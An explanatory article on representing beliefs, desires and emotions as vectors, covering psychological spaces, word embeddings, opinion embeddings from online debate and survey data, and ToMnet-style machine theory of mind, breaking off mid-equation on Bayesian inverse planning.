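# Representing mental states as vectors in learned embedding spaces

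## Mental states, vectors and learned spaces

A mental state is a condition of a mind, such as a belief, a desire, an intention or an emotion, that helps to explain behaviour. Psychologists have represented such states as positions in geometric spaces since the 1950s. More recently, neural networks have learned spaces of this kind from text, survey answers and recorded behaviour. These spaces represent each state as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Questions about minds then become partly questions about distance and direction, such as whether two opinions lie close together or in which direction fear increases. Researchers now use the same terms for vectors that represent the states of people, of computer models and of characters in stories.

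### Beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions

In philosophy, to believe something is to regard it as true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) classes belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. Propositional attitudes have the standard form "S A that P", where a subject S takes an attitude A towards a proposition P. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might doubt or fear it. Because attitude and proposition vary independently, a vector representing a mental state needs to encode both. If it encoded only the topic of life on Alpha Centauri, hoping and doubting would have the same vector.

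A false belief ought to change to match the world, whereas an unfulfilled desire calls for a change in the world (Tappolet, 2025, *Foundations of Emotion*). Intention adds a commitment that desire can lack. A diner may want the dessert more than anything else on the menu and still not have decided to order it. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise what a person does over time. Intentions fit the "that P" pattern less neatly than beliefs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that "I intend to go home" is hard to restate as an attitude to a proposition, and philosophers disagree about whether the object of an intention is a proposition or an action.

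Emotions are even more mixed. When someone opens the fridge and finds spoiled food, their disgust combines a feeling, a slower heartbeat, a wrinkled nose, an urge to get rid of the food and a negative appraisal of it. Theorists disagree about which of these parts is essential, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they broadly agree that emotions and moods have valence, meaning they are pleasant or unpleasant.

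Many of these states persist when the person isn't attending to them. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. His belief is a standing one, and it becomes occurrent when the thought comes to him. Emotion words can also refer to either kind of state, since a person who "fears dogs" may feel no fear at the moment. Beliefs also come in degrees. Philosophers and statisticians write a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

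Machine-learning researchers often work with a simplified version of this scheme. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes an agent by its belief (for instance, a probability distribution over possible states of the world), its desire (a ranking of future states) and its intention, which it forms from the other two and then acts on. As a working criterion for systems with unlabelled parts, Andreas counts a component as a belief if it holds a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and as a desire if it is independent of those observations but holds a lot of information about what the agent does.

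### Psychological spaces before neural networks

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) made an early map of word meanings in *The Measurement of Meaning*. They had people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good to bad or strong to weak. This method, the semantic differential, gives each word a list of ratings. Many of the scales rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can reduce them to three underlying dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity. A word's position on these dimensions is a vector that records what the word connotes to the raters, rather than what any of them believes.

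Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, drew a similar map for emotion. He argued that emotions form a circle in a plane, with pleasure opposite displeasure on the horizontal axis and arousal opposite sleepiness on the vertical one. Most psychologists at the time treated sadness, anger, elation and other emotions as six to twelve separate dimensions. In one test, 36 students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories and then arranged the categories around a circle. Ten produced exactly the predicted order. Russell used the sorting to calculate an angle for every word, counting from pleasure at 0°: happy was at 7.8°, delighted at 24.9° and excited at 48.6°.

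Those angles give a convenient example of vector arithmetic. Draw each word as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the circle. Happy then has the coordinates (0.991, 0.136) and excited has (0.661, 0.750). Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

√((0.991 − 0.661)² + (0.136 − 0.750)²) ≈ 0.70

Cosine similarity compares only the angle between the arrows. Multiply the matching coordinates, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths, which here is 1:

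0.991 × 0.661 + 0.136 × 0.750 ≈ 0.76

Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It can disagree with distance. If the arrow for "excited" has length 1 and is halved to represent mild excitement, its cosine similarity with the original is still 1, but the two points are 0.5 apart.

A direction is a line through the space along which one property increases. Arousal increases along (0, 1), so a word's position in that direction is its second coordinate, which is 0.136 for happy and 0.750 for excited. A direction need not follow an axis. Russell's scheme puts the category of excitement along the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), where happy scores 0.80 and excited scores 1.00.

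Two numbers leave out a good deal about an emotion. Afraid and angry fall in the same quadrant of Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and aroused, and their coordinates don't show what the fear or anger is about. Some theorists reject the plane altogether and propose distinct innate processes for fear, anger, disgust and a few other emotions. Russell also distinguished people's knowledge of emotion words from the emotions they feel. The sorting task drew on students' knowledge of the words, whatever they were feeling at the time. Only a separate study, of 343 people's reports of their current moods, concerned felt emotions.

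The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a general theory of such spaces. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004), a conceptual space consists of "quality dimensions", the respects in which things resemble each other or differ, such as weight, pitch or brightness. An object is a point, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A concept is a region, and Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions, meaning that if two points belong to the region, so does every point between them. For example, if two shades both count as red, any shade between them should too.

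Convexity connects with the psychology of prototypes. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, which is easy to explain if a concept has a centre and a periphery. Prototypes can also produce convex regions. If each category has one prototype, assigning every point to the nearest prototype by ordinary Euclidean distance divides the space into convex cells, known as a Voronoi tessellation. On Russell's circle, with pleasure at 0° and excitement at 45°, the boundary lies at 22.5°, so delighted falls just inside excitement. The students were more divided, with 15 putting delighted under pleasure, 16 under excitement and 5 elsewhere. Russell's angle comes from those choices, so the agreement doesn't test the theory, but the example shows how much information a sharp boundary discards.

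Hernández Conde disputes the case for convexity in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. He objects that the arguments for it rest on controversial assumptions, that regions can lose their convexity under other measures of distance, and that combining convex properties can produce a non-convex region. Gärdenfors claimed only that convexity is necessary for a natural concept, and admitted that in practice hardly anyone knows what the relevant dimensions are outside perception.

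### How a network learns a space

A learned space avoids that difficulty because nobody has to name its dimensions in advance, but its individual coordinates may not mean anything on their own.

Word embeddings are the simplest case. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an item, so that distances between items carry information. In word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, every word starts with random numbers, and a small network predicts which words occur near each other. Suppose that *glad* currently has the vector (0.2, 0.1), that *smile* has the vector (1, 0) in its role as a neighbour, and that the two occur together in the text. The network multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results to get 0.2, which a standard function converts into a probability of 0.55 that the words are neighbours. The correct probability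 is 1, and one common measure of the error, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, is 0.60.

Gradient descent uses calculus to find the direction of change that most reduces such an error, then moves the numbers in that direction step by step. One step moves *glad* to (0.65, 0.1), which raises the probability to 0.66 and lowers the error to 0.42. Training repeats this over a huge number of word pairs, and moves vectors in the opposite direction when two words do not occur together. *Pleased* and *glad* occur near many of the same words, so training changes their vectors in similar ways and they end up close to each other, although no one labelled them as similar. The method learns only from which words occur together, and *happy* and *sad* also appear in similar sentences, so words can be close in the space without describing similar feelings.

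Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes a new one for each occurrence. It splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up an embedding for each, and passes these through a stack of layers. Each position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head scores the earlier positions for relevance and adds a mixture of their information weighted by those scores, so the vector at "she" can include information about Pat from an earlier sentence. Other components transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the resulting vector into a probability for every possible next token. During training, gradient descent adjusts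 the network's weights (its stored numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable.

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and position while it processes an input. It exists only while the network is running, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. This difference loosely resembles the one between occurrent and standing beliefs, and a finding about activations likewise concerns what the network is computing on a given text, not everything it has stored. Researchers look for information in activations with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property from them. They test what they find by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

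### Whose state a vector stands for

None of this settles whose mental state an activation represents. Andreas illustrates the problem with a toy encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles from this source, without labelling who wrote which. A probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author's beliefs. Yet the network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs. Andreas concludes that, in a model trained on writers who disagree, beliefs exist only for the individual agents that the model represents in context.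 This is convincing for the toy case but less obviously right for today's chat models, because further training pushes them towards a single persona.

At least five kinds of vector are called mental-state vectors. The question of whether a bowling ball falls faster than a leaf is enough to tell them apart.

When thousands of people answer the same set of questions, a network can place each person in a space according to their answers. Each vector represents a person's opinions, at least as they reported them. Researchers can check the vector by testing whether it predicts answers that the network has not yet processed.

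Suppose instead that a network processes the recorded bets of someone who wagers on which object will land first. The network's summary of those bets represents the beliefs and goals of the person being observed, and it is tested by how well it predicts their next bet. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use, in which a household robot must recognise a user's false belief about where a cup is. Such a summary may predict behaviour very well without resembling anything in the agent's head.

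A third kind of vector is a belief state, which in the technical sense is a probability distribution over hidden causes, given what has been observed. Whether the leaf keeps up depends on whether there is air in the chamber. After a few drops, an observer who follows the rules of probability might assign 0.7 to a vacuum and 0.3 to air, giving the belief state (0.7, 0.3). These numbers measure how far the evidence supports each possibility, which is not quite what people ordinarily mean by believing. Someone with a ticket in a large fair lottery may give a probability of 0.9999 to losing and still regard the outcome as open.

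The last two kinds both occur in language models and are the easiest to confuse. Andreas gave GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, a story in which Pat watches the two objects fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect. The continuation contains a belief that the model attributed to Pat and a conflicting statement that the model treated as true. A probe trained on such text might detect either one, or only that the word "incorrect" was about to appear.

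A claim about one of these vectors may not hold for another. A network's map of survey answers can predict how people will vote without showing what the network itself treats as true. A model can represent Pat's mistake accurately without making the same mistake. Evidence that activations encode a correct probability distribution does not show that the model has opinions, since the distribution may describe only which text is likely to come next.

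In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) brought the older traditions together in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. They took the idea of a conceptual space from Gärdenfors, replaced its points with probability distributions, and asked the model after each sentence of a short story how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The distances between the six emotions in the model's ratings correlated at 0.93 with distances in valence and arousal from human ratings of emotion words. Six emotions yield only fifteen distances, so this correlation, though striking, rests on few comparisons. It concerns how the model arranges emotions when it rates stories. It gives no reason to think that the model is sad, and because the ratings apply to each story as a whole, they do not identify which character is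 sad.

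## Placing people's beliefs in an embedding space

Records of who agrees with what are enough to train a network to arrange opinions in a space. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) did this with data from Debate.org, where one user argued for a proposition, another argued against it, and others voted. Each statement that people could accept or reject is a point in the space, and a person's position depends on the statements they supported.

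### From votes to distances

The records run from October 2007 to September 2018 and contain 68,900 distinct debate titles. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to discard titles that don't express a belief, such as "Rap battle". That left 59,986 titles, on which 40,280 users had taken a side 197,306 times (the paper's methods section gives 192,307). GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges on 44 of 50 sampled titles, but it could be inconsistent. For example, it rejected "should gay marriage be legal?" but kept "Should gay marriage be allowed???"

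The researchers then turned each vote into a sentence. A vote for the title "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a vote against it became the same sentence with "disagree" in place of "agree". They left out ties and counted debaters as voters for the side they had argued.

To turn these sentences into vectors, they started with Sentence-BERT, a network that converts a whole sentence into 768 numbers and places sentences with similar meanings close together. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on new data, using sets of three beliefs. Suppose that many users who defended abortion also supported same-sex marriage. With the defence of abortion as the anchor, support for same-sex marriage can serve as the positive example. The negative example is either the anchor's direct opposite or a belief that often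 went with that opposite. The more users shared two beliefs, the more likely the pair was to appear as anchor and positive. Training used about 1.35 million of these triplets and reduced the following error, known as the triplet loss:

L = max(‖s_a − s_p‖ − ‖s_a − s_n‖ + ε, 0)

The vectors s_a, s_p and s_n represent the anchor, the positive and the negative, and the double bars mean Euclidean distance. The margin ε, which was 5, is how much farther from the anchor the negative has to be than the positive. If the positive is 12 units from the anchor and the negative is 14 units away, the loss is 12 − 14 + 5 = 3, and gradient descent changes the network's weights to move the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. At distances of 10 and 16, the loss is max(−1, 0) = 0, so that triplet no longer changes the weights. Because people combine beliefs in different ways, the same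 pair can be a positive example in some triplets and a negative one in others, and its final distance is a compromise between them.

Before fine-tuning, Sentence-BERT placed the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in only 38% of triplets from debates set aside for testing. This is worse than guessing, probably because an anchor and its direct opposite share every word except "agree" and "disagree". Fine-tuning raised the score to 67% on the test debates and 95% on the training debates. The gap suggests that much of what the network learned was specific to particular debates. Fine-tuning also lowered the correlation between the network's similarity scores and human ratings on a standard test of sentence meaning, from 0.88 to 0.72.

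Fine-tuning concentrated the variation in the embedding space into fewer directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the top ten accounted for 69% of the variation after fine-tuning, compared with 40% before. Statements about God form two clusters along the first direction, and so do statements about abortion, with belief in God at the same end as opposition to abortion. Opinions about Harry Potter and *Twilight* also form two clusters, but only along the third and fourth directions, which have little to do with politics.

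### A person as an average

Lee and colleagues represent a person by the mean of their belief vectors:

u = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N) / N

Here b₁ to b_N are the vectors of the N beliefs the person expressed. Debate.org users could also state their party, religion and positions on 48 major issues in their profiles. The researchers left these answers out of training and used them only to check the results. With the original Sentence-BERT vectors, Democrats and Republicans were mixed together, as were Christians and atheists. After fine-tuning, each pair separated clearly along the main direction. The distance between the average supporter and the average opponent of an issue correlated at 0.63 with the gap between the two parties on that issue. This distance was largest for gay marriage and relatively small for smoking bans and free trade. These results are good evidence that the space captured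 partisan sorting among the site's users, which is expected because training pulls together beliefs that people tend to hold together.

Predicting votes is a harder test. For each unseen debate, the researchers computed one vector for agreeing and another for disagreeing, and predicted that the user would choose the one closer to the user's average vector. This was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the side that was more common in the training votes. The same method was right 56.5% of the time with general sentence similarity and no fine-tuning, so training on the voting records added only two or three percentage points. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, was right 54% of the time when given the user's earlier beliefs in its prompt, but this result is weak evidence about current models.

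Accuracy was slightly lower, at 57%, in each of two stricter versions of the test. In one, the test users were absent from the training data. In the other, the network learned from earlier debates and predicted votes in later ones. Prediction was difficult partly because most users had few earlier votes. The average in the prediction task was about 11, and accuracy was higher for users with more. Votes on religion and philosophy were also easier to predict than votes on sports or games.

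### Relative dissonance

Averages over all votes hide a strong pattern, which Lee and colleagues describe with a measure called relative dissonance. Let d_min be the distance from a person to the closer side of a new debate and d_max the distance to the farther side. The difference d_max − d_min shows how much closer one side is, but a difference of 10 means more when the distances are 10 and 20 than when they are 20 and 30. Dividing by the shorter distance takes account of this:

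d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

Distances of 20 and 30 give d* = (30 − 20) / 20 = 0.5, while distances of 10 and 20 give 1. Since d* equals the larger distance divided by the smaller, minus one, a value of 0.5 means the farther side is one and a half times as far away as the closer one.

When d* was near 0, people chose the closer side about half the time. The proportion rose in a roughly straight line and approached 100% at a d* of about 1.5. A line through those two points puts the probability of choosing the closer side at about 0.5 + d*/3. For distances of 20 and 30, where d* is 0.5, that is 67%. By the same formula, the overall accuracy of 59% implies an average d* of about 0.27. In a typical debate, then, the farther side was only about a quarter farther away than the closer one, and near-certain choices were rare.

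The rise comes from how training arranges the space. If someone has voted only on religion and then meets a debate about whether Batman could beat Spider-Man, few past votes connect the two subjects. Training has therefore done little to move either side of the Batman debate towards the person's beliefs, so both sides are about equally far away and choosing the closer one is no better than guessing. If the new debate is about school prayer, many people with similar religious views have probably voted on related questions, mostly on the same side, and training has pulled that side closer and pushed the other away. Consistent with this, the average d* of a subject category correlated at 0.92 with how well the method predicted votes in it.

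Lee and colleagues connect the pattern with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. On their account, a belief farther from a person's existing ones would cause more dissonance, and people tend to choose the side that causes less. They say they use "dissonance" broadly, to mean distance, and they did not measure discomfort. The same curve would appear if people followed their party, or if one underlying value led them to both opinions. It would also appear for choices that involve no conflict. A film service that placed viewers near their past favourites would probably find that they nearly always picked the closer of two films when the other was much farther away, but this would not show that the farther film made them uncomfortable. A better test would measure people's discomfort as they read each statement and check whether distance predicts it.

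Distance also doesn't distinguish beliefs that conflict from beliefs that are unrelated. Believing in God doesn't conflict with preferring PlayStation to Xbox, however far apart the two beliefs are. Comparing two sides of one debate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because d* depends on d_min, which is large for unfamiliar subjects.

Averaging a person's beliefs also hides how far apart they are. If one person has beliefs at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and another has two beliefs at (0, 0), both have an average of (0, 0). Their d* is therefore identical in every new debate, although only the first person holds beliefs that might conflict. Lee and colleagues measure this spread with the effective radius, which is the square root of the average squared distance between a person's beliefs and their mean. It is 10 for the first person and 0 for the second. They found that people with a larger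 radius were harder to predict, even among users with similar numbers of votes. In one respect the radius is closer than d* to the ordinary idea of dissonance, since it concerns beliefs the person already holds. Energy models of dissonance go further and score how well particular beliefs fit together.

The votes are imperfect evidence of belief. Voters recorded which side they agreed with after a debate, so some votes may reflect a debater's persuasiveness more than the voter's settled opinion, and some debaters may have argued a side for practice. Most of the data came from the United States, and all of it came from people who took part in online debates. The space also gives each statement a single position across eleven years, although American opinion on gay marriage changed a good deal in that time.

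Other models relax the assumption that one arrangement fits every period and every group. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes separate vectors for survey questions, respondents and time periods, so that the meaning of a question and the beliefs that go with it can shift. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) keep one embedding for each item but learn separate weights for each group of respondents. Their model can then represent one group that associates leadership with decisiveness and another that associates it with collaboration, instead of averaging them into a view that neither group holds.

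### Similar words and opposite opinions

Psychologists have applied the same kind of network to questionnaires. A vector usually stands for a question, and the aim is to predict how answers to two questions will correlate across many people. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, began with a sentence network that gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of 0.32 to "I make friends easily" and 0.35 to "I keep in the background". All three statements concern sociability, and the network gave nearly the same score to the statement that agrees with the first as to the one that opposes it.

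They corrected this in two stages. They first took about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent, contradictory or neutral, gave the contradictory pairs negative similarity scores, and trained the network to reproduce the scores. They then trained it on correlations from real surveys. In a preregistered study with new questions, the network's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between single questions, and at 0.84 with those between whole scales, which combine several questions. The first figure measures something different from Lee and colleagues' accuracy of 0.59. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised network all predicted such correlations better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic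 experts.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method to obtain opposites. It subtracts the average vector of all 57 items in a values questionnaire from each item's vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the questionnaire's average is (10, 0). The large first coordinate represents what all the items share, such as their phrasing, and gives the two vectors a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

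Subtracting the average guarantees some negative similarities, because the remaining vectors add up to zero and can't all point the same way. These negative values fall in the right places to a fair extent. The method explained 55% of the variance in how similar the questionnaire's 19 value dimensions are in human data from 49 countries.

These successes may reveal less about minds than they seem to. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires from their wording, describes a theory in which survey items relate to each other largely because of what they mean. Someone who says they make friends easily will rarely say they find it hard, and a network can predict that from the sentences alone. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) cautions that items can also be similar because they share wording, whereas real answers show how the items work in practice.

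The wording problem can be serious for political opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) took 875 statements by participants in online deliberations and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one with the same opinion in different words and one with the opposite opinion in mostly the same words. An embedding that tracks opinion should place the first version closer to the original. Sentence-T5-XL, the best of four widely used networks, did so 48% of the time. The other three scored between 6% and 27%, including 8% for the network that Hommel and Arslan had started from. On ordinary statements and votes, all four scored between 58% and 65%, apparently because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary.

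Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting similarity into two parts, one from the directions that carry opinion and one from all the others. Cosine similarity adds the two with equal weight, so the result looks right when both parts favour the same statement, but it can favour similar wording over similar opinion when they disagree. Training on synthetic triplets in which wording and opinion conflict raised Sentence-T5-XL's score from 48% to 80% on the difficult cases, but only from 65% to 69% on ordinary ones.

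A different remedy left the network unchanged. For each topic, the researchers used participants' votes to learn a matrix L that reduces every vector to 20 numbers, and then scored how much a person would like a statement by

U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

where a is the vector of something the person wrote and x is the vector of the statement. A score closer to zero means a better match. This correctly ordered 78% of ordinary comparisons and 81% of the difficult ones, so the original vectors must already have contained the information about opinion, in directions that overall distance drowned out. The drawback is that the matrix needs votes on the topic in question, although about 50 labelled comparisons were enough to beat the general method.

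### Predicting one person's answers

Text may matter less when the aim is to fill in answers that a particular person skipped. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) trained a network that learns vectors for people and answer options from who chose what and from details such as age and gender. The network doesn't process the wording of the questions. To predict an answer, it scores the person against each option the way word2vec scores a pair of words. If a person is at (1, 0.5) and the two options are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 1 and 0.5, which a standard formula turns into probabilities of 62% and 38%.

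On American opinion polls covering 76,000 people and 500 questions, random guessing would get 28% of missing answers right. Fine-tuned language models given some of each person's other answers got about 56%. The much smaller network matched or beat language models across three datasets. The network does need the wording of a question that no one has answered yet, so Suh and colleagues used a linear map to convert a language model's activations for the new question into positions in the learned space.

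Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, represent a person as a small change to a language model's weights. They first fine-tune the model on everyone's answers, then learn a separate correction for each person:

W_u = W₀ + sU(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, s is a fixed scale, and U, Σ and V describe the adjustment that everyone shares. Only C_u, a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, is specific to each person, apart from a small further correction in the full method. Each person supplied only about 20 to 40 answers, too few to treat the grid's 4,096 numbers as a detailed description of that person. The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that a more compact version of the method predicted correctly, using Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. "Shared model" is the best of five versions without personal corrections, and the last column is for GPT-5 with five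 relevant earlier answers in its prompt.

| Survey | Shared model | With personal corrections | GPT-5 with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in science | 74 | 79 | 70 |
| Gender and leadership | 66 | 69 | 64 |
| Family and relationships | 60 | 65 | 62 |
| Economic inequality | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| General Social Survey | 56 | 46 | 51 |

Personal corrections raised accuracy by three to five points on four surveys but lowered it by ten on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of social attitudes. Much of the accuracy evidently comes from knowing how people in general answer. The variation between surveys makes it hard to give a single figure for how well a person's vector predicts their opinions.

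In one of the datasets that Suh and colleagues used, a set of questions on personality, economic preferences and reasoning, people who answered the same question again later gave the same answer 82% of the time. Suh and colleagues treat this as an upper bound for prediction accuracy, but a model could exceed it. If someone picks one of two answers 90% of the time, two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

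## Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour

An observer who sees a pedestrian turn left at a junction has to infer what the pedestrian wants and what they believe about the streets ahead. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to do a simple version of this. ToMnet received recordings of artificial agents moving around a grid and predicted what they would do next. It represented the observed agents' states as vectors, and several later systems build on its design.

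### How ToMnet works

ToMnet has three parts, which train together. The character network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, where an episode is one run through one maze. It processes each episode separately and adds up the results:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

Here τ₁ to τ_N are recordings of N past episodes, each a sequence of maze states and moves, and f is a network that turns a recording into a short vector. The character embedding is the sum of these vectors, so the order of the episodes doesn't affect it. If two episodes give (0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.2), the embedding is (0.9, −0.1). An agent with no recorded past gets the zero vector.

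The mental-state network takes the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(τ_current up to step t − 1, e_char)

The prediction network combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to occupy, weighted towards the near future.

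The training error has one term for each of these predictions, all with equal weight. For the next move, it is

L_action = −log π̂(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

where π̂ is the probability that ToMnet gave to the move a_t that the agent actually made in state x_t. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. None of the three terms compares e_mental with anything inside the agent, so training rewards any summary that makes behaviour predictable.

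### What the embeddings recorded

Rabinowitz and colleagues first studied agents that had no goals and moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the possible moves. They then studied scripted agents that pursued goals in mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each maze contained four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one and planned the best route to it. ToMnet received a single move from each of up to ten past episodes. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, the embeddings of 100 agents clustered by preferred object, although nobody had labelled the preferences.

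The next agents were neural networks that had learned by trial and error. Some were blind and received only their previous move and reward. Others could see the 5-by-5 area around them but had no memory, and a third kind had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions about another 120. It now needed a character embedding of eight numbers, and the researchers could find little structure in it.

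The structure appeared when the researchers penalised the embedding for carrying more information. Only four of its eight numbers then remained in use. Two separated the three kinds of agent, and the other two separated agents by preferred object. The embeddings also split the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. An embedding can evidently encode a preference or a strategy without forming neat clusters.

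The errors on the 120 test agents show how much each embedding contributed. For the last two rows, the researchers gave ToMnet the embeddings of other agents.

| Version of ToMnet | Error on next move | Error on objects consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, characters shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |
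| Both, mental states shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |

An error of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.33 for the move the agent made, and an error of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.48. Shuffling the character embeddings worsened object predictions far more than shuffling the mental states did, so most of the information about preferences was in the character embedding.

### Objects that move out of sight

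In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches a character leave an object in one place. Someone moves it while the character isn't looking, and the child has to say where the character believes it is. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for ToMnet. An agent had to reach a subgoal before going to its preferred object, and when it stepped on the subgoal there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would swap places. The agent had only a 5-by-5 view, so it couldn't detect a swap more than two squares away, but ToMnet received the whole maze, including the swap. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents with sight and memory, using four past episodes to characterise each, and tested it on another 40.

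In hand-built scenarios, an agent saw its preferred object, walked away to the subgoal and then chose its next move. A swap within two squares of the agent made it much less likely to turn back, but a swap farther away didn't change its choice. ToMnet predicted the same pattern. In ordinary episodes, ToMnet's predictions changed more gradually with distance than the agent's behaviour did, so it predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent couldn't have detected.

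ToMnet produced similar predictions even when its training episodes contained no swaps. It had learned something general about agents with limited sight, but this may have been simpler than the idea of a false belief. A rule that agents react to nearby changes and otherwise return to where they last saw the object would be enough to produce these predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to ToMnet's observation of competent agents rather than to any special feature of its architecture.

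The ToMnet researchers also tried to obtain beliefs directly, by training the agents to report a probability for each object being on each of the 121 squares or absent, and training ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. This method needs examples of what agents believe, which are much harder to collect from people. The reports also came from a separate output that had no influence on the agents' movements, so predicting a report isn't quite the same as finding the belief that guided a move.

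### When different minds act alike

Suppose an apple and a banana are behind two doors. Ann wants the apple and believes it is behind the left door. Ben wants the banana and believes it is behind the left door. Both go left.

Suppose there is an apple behind one of two doors and a banana behind the other. Let b be 1 for someone who believes the apple is on the left and −1 for someone who believes the banana is. Let d be 1 for wanting the apple and −1 for wanting the banana. A person goes left whenever b × d = 1, so Ann, with the vector (1, 1), and Ben, with (−1, −1), both go left. A network that predicts which door people choose could store b and d, both with their signs reversed, or only their product, and its error would be the same. We therefore can't tell from good predictions which part of its vector represents belief and which represents desire. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026),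 in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, call the inference "ill-posed" because any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

More observations help if they separate desire from belief. If Ann later finds both fruits in plain view and takes the apple, her preference is clear, and we can then infer what she believed when she turned left earlier. ToMnet can use such evidence because its agents keep the same preferences across episodes. But its two embeddings separate lasting traits from temporary states, not desires from beliefs. When the agents had different fields of view, the character embedding also encoded how far they could see, a lasting trait that affects their beliefs. Lasting beliefs are also hard to distinguish from preferences, because someone who has avoided a café for years thinking it has closed behaves much like someone who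 dislikes it.

*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assistants in smart glasses should learn a "mental world model" of the user, and describes work on predicting a wearer's goals. An assistant needs to know those goals to help. If the wearer opens a cupboard full of plates, telling them where the cups are is useful only if they wanted a cup.

### Naming the variables in advance

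Bayesian inverse planning deals with the ambiguity by giving beliefs and goals separate variables from the start. The researcher specifies how an agent with each combination would act, then uses the rules of probability to work backwards from the actions. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, applied it to a puzzle in which a player collects keys to reach a gem. For a maze where every move has a predictable result, their calculation comes down to

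P(g, s₀ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(s₀) × P(a₁ | s₀, g) × … × P(a_T | s_{T−1}, g)

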